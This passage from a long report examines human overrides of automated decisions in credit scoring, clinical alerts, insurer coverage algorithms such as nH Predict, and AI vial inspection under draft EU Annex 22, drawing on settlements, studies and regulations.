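Reviewers did best when they noticed a contradiction in the algorithm's output, such as a recommended refusal alongside factors mostly in the applicant's favour. The algorithm was already very accurate, so the whole gain came from a small number of corrected errors. According to Lu, reviewers prevented wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of bad loans.

This suggests that the bank that refused the plumber could make a simple improvement by showing the officer the data behind the score. A screen that shows only "571, refuse" gives her nothing to check, but if it also showed "unemployed" beside three years of income from a plumbing business, she could see that something was wrong.

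The studies also suggest that a lender should consider why an application is difficult before sending it to an officer. If the applicant has left few records, a half-hour conversation can supply the missing information. Other applicants have complicated finances, with several loans from different lenders. Officers in both the American car-loan experiment and the Chinese study did worse on complex cases. A lender should therefore give its officers the applications with thin or missing data and leave most of the complicated ones to a well-tested model.

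### Earnest and its unrecorded overrides

Earnest, an American student lender, agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over how it used models and underwriters. The *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office sets out the state's allegations and the settlement terms. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

Earnest's models produced a score that recommended whether to lend and at what rate. Formally, a senior credit officer or a committee had to approve any exception, but the state alleged that underwriters could override the model on both points until 2018. Earnest had no written policy on how to make exceptions and did not routinely record them. Underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider, but it did not explain how to weigh them. One underwriter might offer a better rate to an applicant with a job at a top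 law firm, and some applicants with similar finances got different results. Staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

The state also alleged that Earnest built a later model partly or wholly to reproduce those earlier decisions. If so, the model may have repeated the underwriters' habits even after they lost the freedom to override. When staff do not mark overrides, developers who train a model on past decisions cannot tell an underwriter's whim from company policy.

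Other allegations concerned the software itself. Until September 2017, one model used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which the state said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, an automatic rule rejected anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder. The state also said Earnest had never tested its models for discriminatory effects.

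The settlement requires Earnest to document every decision in which a person judges an applicant's creditworthiness, and to keep the record for four years. For each application, the company must keep the model's inputs and prediction, how it used the prediction, the result, the price offered and, if it made the loan, the repayment history. It must also keep a list of its models, with each model's settings and dates of use. With these records, an outsider could rerun most decisions and compare overridden loans with the rest. The settlement does not expressly require Earnest to record the underwriter's name or the reason for an override. It also does not require Earnest to reconsider any refused application, and the Attorney General decides how to spend the settlement money.

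### Reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to tell refused applicants the specific principal reasons. Under the regulation, a lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. In the case of the Austrian phone customer, the EU's Court of Justice required an explanation of how the company had used her data. An American notice can be much shorter, but even if it gave only "unemployed" as the reason, the plumber would know which fact to dispute.

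An override changes which reasons the lender must give. According to the regulation's official commentary, when a lender uses both a score and human judgment, the reasons must come from the part the applicant failed. If she passed the score but an officer refused her, the notice must give the officer's reasons, so the lender cannot write a lawful notice if the officer recorded only "gut feeling".

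Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's notices were sometimes wrong because employees had to choose reasons from a drop-down menu that at times left out factors the models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school. When the true reason was missing, they chose another. Later, a model generated the reasons automatically. When it failed to produce one, Earnest sent the application to an employee who could not see why the model had rejected it. The settlement requires Earnest to have methods for checking each reason on each notice and for ensuring that it uses models people can interpret.

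The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addressed complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it took the view that a lender cannot excuse a vague refusal notice by citing its algorithm's complexity, and in 2023 that a lender cannot simply choose the nearest reason on a sample form. Circulars are only guidance, but Congress put the duty to give reasons in the statute. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* confirms that the bureau left the regulation's section on refusal notices unchanged when it rewrote other parts in April 2026. Its publisher, the National Consumer Law Center, is an advocacy group that opposes the changes.

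### The end of the effects test

The April 2026 rule, which took effect on 21 July, changed what counts as discrimination. Since 1977, Regulation B had recognised disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because it harms a protected group disproportionately. A lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that the bureau removed this "effects test" and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. A lender can still break the rule by deliberately using a neutral factor as a stand-in for race or another protected trait.

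The legal dispute is over whether the act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits covers the effects of an action. The bureau reads it as excluding them, according to KPMG (2026). When the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied partly on wording about consequences. The credit act lacks that wording, which favours the bureau. Against the bureau's reading, NCLC points to congressional reports from the 1970s that endorsed the effects test for credit, and to decades in which Congress amended the act without rejecting the test. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so judges will decide the question themselves.

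The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the rule, but adopted it as proposed (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington to overturn it. On 29 October the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers brought a second case (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The FTC, which also enforces the credit act, stopped bringing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

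Mortgage applicants can still use the Fair Housing Act, and some states have their own laws against discriminatory effects. In the Earnest settlement, the allegation about colleges' default rates relied partly on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and would be harder to bring under the new rule, but the allegations about overrides relied on the state's consumer protection law, which the CFPB cannot change.

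Overrides are now more exposed to federal discrimination claims than the models, because treating similar applicants differently on account of race is still illegal. The OCC explained in 1997 that if the score alone decides, applicants with different scores are not in the same position, so different results are not unequal treatment. Once officers can override the score, examiners can compare applicants who scored about the same. Suppose that among applicants just below the cut-off, officers approve 12 of 200 white applicants and 3 of 200 Black applicants. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap (p ≈ 0.02), and the lender would have to explain it. Outside mortgages, lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so anyone making this comparison usually has to estimate race from names and addresses.

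The new rule protects neutral models but leaves officers' decisions open to challenge. A cautious lender might therefore conclude that it is safer to forbid overrides, although the rule does not require this. A ban would remove one source of discrimination, but it would also prevent an officer who noticed that the plumber had a job from correcting the model's decision.

### Lighter guidance for banks

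Since 2011, American banks had followed a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7 when testing and managing their models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance still advises banks to test their models, keep a list of them, and have independent experts challenge them. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

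The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and conventional machine learning, including most credit scores. It excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as fixed rules such as refusing anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. For tools outside its scope, the agencies say only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls.

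The OCC withdrew the 1997 guidance on credit scoring in a separate bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued the same day as SR 26-2. The new guidance has no section on overrides to take its place. Its closest remark is that comparing predictions with outcomes helps to evaluate expert judgment when a model's design relies heavily on it.

The agencies argue for lighter guidance on the grounds that a practice suited to one bank may be wrong for another. A small bank that buys a standard score does not need the testing department of a national lender. Detailed advice on generative AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", might also be out of date within a year. In April they planned to ask banks and the public for information about AI before deciding what else to do.

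There are good reasons to adjust the guidance to a bank's size, but weaker ones for leaving out generative AI. A language model that helps to decide loans is harder to rerun and explain than a conventional score, so a bank using one needs more help. The agencies could have set out a few basic expectations, such as recording the model's output and version, without prescribing a method that would soon be obsolete.

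Dropping the advice on overrides saves banks little, because a lender that already stores scores and decisions can calculate both override rates with a simple query. Regulation B still requires lenders to keep the records they used to evaluate a consumer's application, generally for 25 months, but it doesn't require an officer to record why she overrode the score. Since it can take up to two years to find out that a loan is bad, a lender that deletes its files at 25 months has only a few weeks to compare the last of its overrides with the results. Banks can still use the 1997 definitions, but if one bank counts the decisions in its review band and another doesn't, a supervisor can learn little by comparing their override rates.

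## Overrides in medicine: clinicians, alerts and insurers

A lender who approves a loan against a model's advice can usually learn within two years whether that was a mistake, but a doctor who dismisses a warning about combining two drugs may never find out. Most patients who take a risky combination come to no harm, and those who fall ill may do so for other reasons. Who can override medical software, and how fast, depends on whether the software advises a clinician, treats the patient by itself, or helps decide what an insurer pays for.

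| What the software does | Who can override it | How quickly | What the record usually contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns a doctor who is prescribing a drug | The doctor | In seconds, before the order goes through | The warning, the click that dismissed it, and sometimes a reason picked from a list |
| Adjusts a patient's insulin | The patient, or a parent | At any time, but insulin already given keeps working for hours | Doses, commands and alarms |
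| Predicts how long an insurer's customer will need care | The insurer's staff beforehand, an appeal reviewer afterwards | In days | The refusal notice and any appeal, but not always the software's output |

### A pump that doses by itself

A closed-loop insulin system consists of a glucose sensor, a pump and a dosing algorithm. The sensor typically sends a reading every five minutes. The algorithm predicts the patient's glucose level, and the pump delivers more or less insulin to match. A doctor chooses some of the settings and looks at the data weeks later, so only the patient can override a dose in time. She can suspend the pump or switch to manual control, but if she is asleep, an alarm must wake her first.

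American device rules require insulin pumps that take commands from separate dosing software to keep a good audit trail, recording all the insulin delivered, each command and confirmation, malfunctions, lost connections, and alarms with the user's response. But some patients who find the algorithm too cautious enter carbohydrates they haven't eaten to get more insulin. The log then shows a meal that never happened, and a doctor who reads it may advise the patient about midnight snacks. Designers could prevent this by giving patients an open way to ask for more insulin and recording it as an override.

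### Why doctors dismiss most drug alerts

Prescribing software checks each order against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. Most alerts are soft blocks, which the prescriber can override. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, reports that doctors override a median of 87% of drug interaction alerts, with rates ranging from 49% to 96% across health systems. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* attributes the high override rates to poor visual design, inconsistent drug databases and alerts with little clinical relevance.

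Some alerts reach the wrong person or come too late. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment after they had completed it. Another was meant for doctors admitting patients to hospital, but also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. More often, the alert is accurate but unhelpful. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, reviewers rated most alerts as correct in content but many as irrelevant to the patient. For example, a correct warning that two drugs together raise potassium adds nothing if the doctor has already ordered daily potassium tests for that reason.

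Doctors may override an alert much more often when the patient has taken the drug before. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%, with rates ranging from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and, the study's figures imply, only about 4% (37 of 949) when the patient had not. It is unclear from the override rate whether doctors were reasonably continuing a drug that the patient tolerated or renewing old prescriptions without much thought.

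### Were the dismissals right?

Reviewers have checked patients' charts to judge whether each override of an alert was appropriate. Poly and colleagues (2020) systematically reviewed these studies and found that the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. The range is wide partly because the studies covered different kinds of alert. Nanji and colleagues (2018) judged that about 60% of inpatient overrides at a large American teaching hospital were appropriate.

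Wong and colleagues (2018) found that about 82% of alert overrides in intensive care were appropriate. Inappropriate overrides were about six times as likely as appropriate ones to be followed by an actual or potential drug injury. The 18% of overrides that were inappropriate would therefore account for more than half of these actual or potential injuries (18 × 6 = 108, against 82 × 1). *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* suggests that after enough false alarms, clinicians override by habit and miss alerts that could have prevented harm.

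### Fewer alerts, or alerts that are harder to dismiss

The same review of shared decision support describes a medical centre whose system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four per admission that mattered. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, and doctors accepted the new version more readily. If the redesign removed only insignificant alerts, one in three of those remaining would matter, up from one in twelve. But it could also have removed some of the significant ones, so better acceptance does not prove that patients were safer.

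Hospitals can also make alerts harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2%, and reminders 1.0%. The hospital did not assign the levels at random, so doctors may have heeded the stronger alerts partly because they flagged worse problems.

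Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of an alert that doctors could hardly get past when they ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can cause dangerous bleeding in people who take it. Doctors dropped the second drug after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group, but the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A hard block suits an order that nobody could have a good reason to place, such as Citigroup's sale of $444 billion of shares. Some patients need both warfarin and the antibiotic, so the hospital has to provide a quick way past the block, such as a pharmacist on call at night.

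### When the advice is wrong

Doctors who dismiss nine alerts in ten can still trust other software too much. To test for this automation bias, several experiments have given doctors advice that the researchers knew to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own, and about 11 percentage points less often with advice from a deliberately biased model. Visual explanations of the model's reasoning did not eliminate the effect, as *AI Consilium* (2026) notes in its summary of such trials.

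Training does not eliminate it either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomised 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had received 20 hours of instruction in using AI. One group received a language model's advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases and scored 73%. The other group received advice without errors and scored 85%.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the model's answer 34% of the time if no cited source supported it and 77% of the time if one did. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept their own answer 92% of the time if no cited source supported the model's answer, but only 35% of the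 time if one did. Physicians were thus more willing to accept an answer with a supporting citation, whether or not it was correct. The researchers did not assign citations at random, so the supported answers may have differed in other ways, but the drop in how often physicians kept their correct answers is very large.

A trial in lung pathology, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), found much less harm. Pathologists judged samples with and without an AI model, in random order. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted judgments, or 2.3%. In 12 cases, which were a tenth of the model's errors and 0.2% of all assisted judgments, the pathologist did worse by adopting the error. A hospital where the model is less accurate should expect more harm. If the model were wrong 10% of the time and pathologists adopted its errors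 at the same rate, they would do worse in about 53 of the same number of judgments.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from good predictions

Doctors may not benefit from an AI's advice even when it is good. In a randomised trial, Goh and colleagues (2024) found that physicians scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone did much better than either group. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, physicians did improve, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but they still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

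In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tried to explain such results by giving professional radiologists AI predictions, contextual information about the patient, both, or neither. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the predictions, on average, did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came largely from the same image.

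An example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose 20% of patients like this one have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in others, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI then flags the same shadow. If its prediction were independent and equally strong evidence, the odds would rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. But if the AI has only detected the shadow she already saw, the probability is still 50%, and its agreement should not make her more confident.

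Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by AI. The AI would then read some scans without a radiologist, which is the opposite of what most oversight rules assume. This approach depends on the hospital being able to tell in advance which cases the AI handles better.

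### The Microsoft study and the physician's veto

AI has since improved a great deal. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) presented results, published in *Science*, for MAI-DxO, which runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time. Generalist physicians working alone were right 22% of the time, or 36% with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. It also ordered cheaper sets of tests. Much of the gain came from stronger underlying language models, and the panel added to it.

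Physicians would do a lot of harm on cases like these if they used a veto to replace the system's diagnosis with their own. Of 1,000 hard cases, the system gets 830 right and 170 wrong. A physician who overruled it whenever she disagreed would get only 360 right, the same as she would without the system. Suppose instead that she is selective and recognises half of the 170 errors. She must still name the right disease, whereas in a yes-or-no decision she could correct an error just by reversing it. If she names the right disease 36% of the time, she corrects about 31 cases, and she loses more than she gains if she wrongly overrules more than 3.7% of the system's correct diagnoses. This estimate is generous, because the cases the system gets wrong are probably harder for her too.

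The study did not test a veto, however. The physicians and the system worked separately, so nobody knows how many of the system's errors a physician would notice or how many of its right answers she would wrongly override. The study also did not include the specialists or teams who normally handle such difficult cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it was a simulation and did not establish effects on patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, on a study of real patients.

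A physician's veto also covers what to do about a diagnosis. The system may be right that a patient probably has a rare inflammation of the blood vessels and needs a biopsy, but the physician may know that the patient took a blood thinner that morning and that nobody recorded it. She should be able to stop the biopsy without showing that the diagnosis is wrong. Stopping for an hour to check usually does little harm, whereas treating the wrong disease can kill the patient. For diagnosis itself, a hospital with a system this accurate could let a physician's disagreement trigger another test or a specialist's opinion, rather than automatically replace the system's answer with hers.

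### The FDA's test of independent review

American law gives the clinician's ability to check advice a legal role. In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the definition of a medical device. Under the current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software falls outside that definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
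- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

Stroke-detection software fails the first criterion because it analyzes brain scans. Software that warns about drug interactions can pass. Software that gives one specific answer, such as an estimate of a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, normally fails the third criterion. But if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. The agency makes no such allowance for software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, reasoning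 that a clinician in a hurry does not have time to review the basis of the advice. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), notes that the agency moved its restriction on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth but still does not explain when a decision counts as "time critical".

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the developer describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how well it did in clinical studies. The software should also show what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing or unexpected inputs. Credit-scoring software designed this way would have shown the loan officer that the plumber's employer field was blank.

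But the test concerns what the software shows and what its maker intends, and the FDA says only that some developers may need to check with users whether it works. The language-model study with 46 physicians suggests that this is not enough. The physicians could look at the cited sources, which are much like the information the FDA wants clinicians to have, yet they resisted wrong answers far less when the answers came with supporting citations. Software that passes the test also needs no FDA clearance and is not covered by the device recall rules, so the clinician's judgment is one of the few protections left. The FDA could ask developers who rely on the exemption to show how many deliberately wrong recommendations clinicians catch.

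### Who may refuse to pay for care

The 2016 law also keeps much administrative software outside device regulation, including software that determines eligibility for health benefits. State insurance law regulates some of this software. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to decide that care is not medically necessary. Software may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Software that an insurer uses in its reviews must consider the patient's own history and circumstances and may not rely solely on data about groups. The insurer must also let state regulators inspect the software.

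California's law lets software approve care without a doctor, but not refuse it. That is reasonable, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can keep a patient from recovering. It also saves doctors' time for cases where a patient might be refused care. Texas has a similar ban on automated refusals, and since July 2026 Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgment.

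None of this guarantees that the doctor thinks about the case. In a lawsuit that the insurer Cigna is contesting, the plaintiffs allege that its doctors denied claims in batches at about one a second (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). California's law sets no minimum time for a review. An inspector could check for this if the audit trail records when the doctor opened each file and when she signed, but an insurer that keeps only the signature has no such evidence.

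State laws also leave out many patients. Federal law largely shields employers that pay their staff's medical bills directly from these laws, and it displaces most state rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover about half of older Americans. In those plans, a physician or another suitable professional must review a refusal on medical grounds. In 2024 the federal Medicare agency told insurers that an algorithm may assist with decisions, but each decision must be based on the individual patient's circumstances.

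### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known dispute over an insurer's algorithm concerns Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others in a database to estimate how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other families sued in Minnesota in November 2023, seeking to represent everyone in the same position.

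The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the software in place of doctors, which UnitedHealth denies. A spokesperson for Optum, the part of the group that includes naviHealth, said that staff use the tool only as a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

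The news site STAT reported that, according to internal documents, managers wanted staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected (InsuranceNewsNet, *Minnesota judge*). For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. Such a target would have left staff with the formal power to override the prediction but a strong reason not to use it. If it applied to each patient, they could hardly override the prediction at all. If it applied to an average, they could let one patient stay longer only by sending another home early.

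In February 2025 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed several claims because federal law displaced them, but it let the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith continue. The plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the question is whether UnitedHealth kept that promise. The court has not answered it, and its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, expressly left for later whether the company used nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

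That order does determine what evidence the plaintiffs can see. UnitedHealth must hand over:

- its policies for these claims since January 2017, two and a half years before it says it began using the software
- documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions
- what it expected to save when it bought naviHealth
- evaluations, pay and discipline records for the staff who recommend how long patients should receive care
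- the work of its internal AI Review Board on the tool.

It does not have to hand over the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the software, so the plaintiffs' experts cannot rerun a patient's prediction the way an investigator could rerun the plumber's score. The staff records may be more useful for this lawsuit, because the dispute is about who made the decision.

The order also mentions a Senate investigation, which reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusals of such care had more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The judge cited the report to explain why older documents were relevant, but did not find that the software had caused the increase. Managers could have decided to refuse more care for other reasons.

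### The disputed 90% figure

Press and social media accounts often give nH Predict an "error rate" of 90%. The number comes from the complaint, which alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If the insurer issued 100,000 refusals, these figures would mean that 200 patients appealed and 180 won. Those 180 are 0.18% of all refusals, and the figures don't show whether the 99,800 refusals that weren't appealed were correct. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, in which case the true error rate is below 90%. But some frail patients with strong cases may have nobody to help them appeal.

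Industry-wide figures are a little more informative. According to Potter, a longtime critic of insurers, Medicare Advantage plans refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals, so at least 9.6% of all refusals were overturned. These figures cover every insurer, whether or not it used an algorithm, and some of the overturned refusals may have been correct given the paperwork the insurer had before the doctor sent more.

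An insurer or a regulator could measure the error rate directly by having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. With 500 cases and an error rate of 20%, the estimate would be accurate to within about 3.5 percentage points. The reviewers would need a record of the patient's condition on the day of the refusal, so the insurer would have to keep one even when nobody appeals.

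### Where the case stands

In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company had known their theory of damages for years. On 1 September the court allowed the change and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 18 September, shows no decision on whether the case can proceed as a class action or on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

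The new defence matters because of how the plaintiffs want to calculate damages. One of their theories is that all members overpaid, because they bought a plan in which doctors would review claims and got one in which software did. If the court accepts that, members could recover part of their premiums without having to show which refusals were wrong. Their alternative is compensation for the breaches themselves, which for a patient like Lokken would probably require working out how many more days of care the plan should have covered.

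## Automated decisions in factories: drug production and machinery

In Europe, a named Qualified Person must certify each batch of medicine before anyone may sell it. This leaves little room to dispute whether a person or software approved the batch, whereas the nH Predict lawsuit is largely about whether doctors or software ended patients' care. Manufacturers now use AI to inspect vials, classify faults and draft procedures, so some of the evidence the Qualified Person relies on may come from a model.

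### Who releases a batch of medicine

Staff who make a batch record the materials, equipment, settings and checks they used, and every deviation from the approved process. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's GMP guide, requires the Qualified Person to ensure that the manufacturer made and tested the batch in line with GMP and the medicine's licence. The records must be complete, and any investigation into the batch must have gone far enough to support a decision. She then signs a certificate and enters it in a register, which the manufacturer keeps available to inspectors for at least five years. The batch stays at the plant or travels under quarantine to another approved site until she certifies it.

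Suppose a cold store that should stay below 8°C reaches 9°C for two hours. The Qualified Person may still certify a batch kept there if it meets its registered specifications, an investigation shows that the effect on quality is negligible, and the firm corrects the cause. But if the medicine's strength falls outside its registered limits, she cannot certify it, even if she is sure the difference is harmless.

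The Qualified Person can hold back any batch, but she can release only those that meet limits she did not set. A batch stays in quarantine unless she releases it. A loan officer who reviews a model's refusals has much less power, because a refusal stands if the officer does nothing.

*Will the EU Concept of the QP spread the World?* explains that every European drug manufacturer must name at least one Qualified Person (QP) who meets the education and experience requirements in EU law, normally a degree in pharmacy or a related science and two years' practical experience. National authorities can suspend a QP who is facing proceedings over a failure of duty. The company that holds the medicine's licence also remains responsible for the product.

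But she does not look at the vials herself. Under Annex 16, she can delegate most of the checks to trained staff or outside firms, and she has to rely on the company's quality system. Her employer may also press her to release a batch that customers are waiting for. Her signature gives little assurance if the evidence behind it is bad, so drug inspectors want rules for the models that produce such evidence.

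### Testing a model that inspects vials

The proposed rules are in the draft Annex 22, part of the same July 2025 consultation as the tougher version of Annex 11. The Commission ran the consultation with PIC/S, an international association of drug inspectorates, and PIC/S's *Annex 22* gives the draft text. It covers trained models in "critical" uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Under the draft, manufacturers should use only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. That rules out models that keep learning and, according to the draft, all generative AI, including language models.

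Drug makers already use AI to look for particles in injectable medicines, an example that *New EMA Reflection Paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence* mentions. Suppose a manufacturer fills 100,000 vials per batch, of which 500 are defective. Its human inspectors catch 90% of the defective vials and wrongly reject 2% of the good ones. (These figures and those that follow are invented.)

Before anyone tests the model, an expert in the process must describe the vials and defects the model will inspect and set the acceptance criteria. The model has to do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer needs to know how well its inspectors perform. Many firms that introduce AI never measure this. Here, the expert decides that the model must flag at least 90% of each kind of defect and no more than 2% of good vials.

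The developers must not have had access to the test images. The manufacturer also has to verify the labels on the images, log who opens them, and record how often it uses them. Otherwise the developers could keep adjusting the model until it passed that particular test.

In the test, the model flags 582 of 600 vials with glass particles, 288 of 300 with fibres and 80 of 100 with cracks. It catches 95% of the defective vials overall but fails because it catches only 80% of the cracked ones. After retraining, it flags 94 of 100 new cracked vials. A model that catches only 90% of cracked vials would flag at least 94 of 100 about 12% of the time, so the manufacturer tests more vials. When the model flags 282 of 300, the same share, that chance falls to about 1%. The draft requires enough test data in each subgroup for this reason.

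The draft also suggests that a model with very low confidence in a result should mark it "undecided". In this factory, those vials go to an inspector. The first batch might look like this:

| Vials | Model accepts | Model is undecided | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 defective | 25 | 40 | 435 |
| 99,500 good | 98,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

Among the undecided vials, the inspector, working at her usual accuracy, catches 36 of the 40 defective ones and wrongly rejects 20 of the 1,000 good ones. The batch then goes out with 29 defective vials, compared with 50 if people had inspected everything. The factory also throws away 520 good vials instead of 1,990.

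Inspectors should not be able to return rejected vials to the batch without a second, better test, even though more than half of the vials the model rejects are good and discarding them seems wasteful. An inspector may find, for example, that the "particle" in a rejected vial is an air bubble. But if she re-inspects all 935 rejects and misses 10% of the defective ones, she returns about 44 defective vials to the batch along with 490 good ones. This raises the number of defective vials in the batch from 29 to 73, which is worse than with no model at all. Inspectors should still examine rejects to find out why the model rejects good vials.

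The model may also get worse in use. Suppose the lamp above the line fades and the model starts accepting half of the defective vials. More than a quarter of the time, a random check of 500 accepted vials would find no defects. The draft would require manufacturers to monitor the model's performance and to check whether its inputs still resemble the data it was designed for. Measuring image brightness would reveal the fading lamp sooner than the random check would. The manufacturer would also have to assess any change to the model, the camera or the vials, and justify a decision not to retest.

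### When a person reviews each output

Under the draft, a manufacturer could test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but the manufacturer would have to describe that person's responsibility, monitor how consistently they work, and keep records of their reviews. For the most critical uses, the person might have to check every output. That would defeat the purpose of the vial model, since looking at 100,000 vials for five seconds each takes about 139 hours.

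Reviewers can miss a fault even when they check every output. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool classified deviations by risk. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. Bhandari and the client noticed that one site had never had a deviation rated high-risk only when they compared several months of results by site. The model had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When words such as "sterile" were missing from a report, the model rated the deviation medium or low.

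That case matters for batch release because a Qualified Person may spend less time on a deviation the system has labelled low-risk. She would need to see figures for each site as well as the batch she is reviewing. The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site that was not in its training data.

### The dispute over generative models

Insisting on repeatable output makes sense because an inspector can then replay any decision. But a repeatable model can repeat its mistakes, as the vial model did with cracks. Human inspectors may reject a vial on one inspection and accept the same vial on the next, and drug makers have long measured how often this happens.

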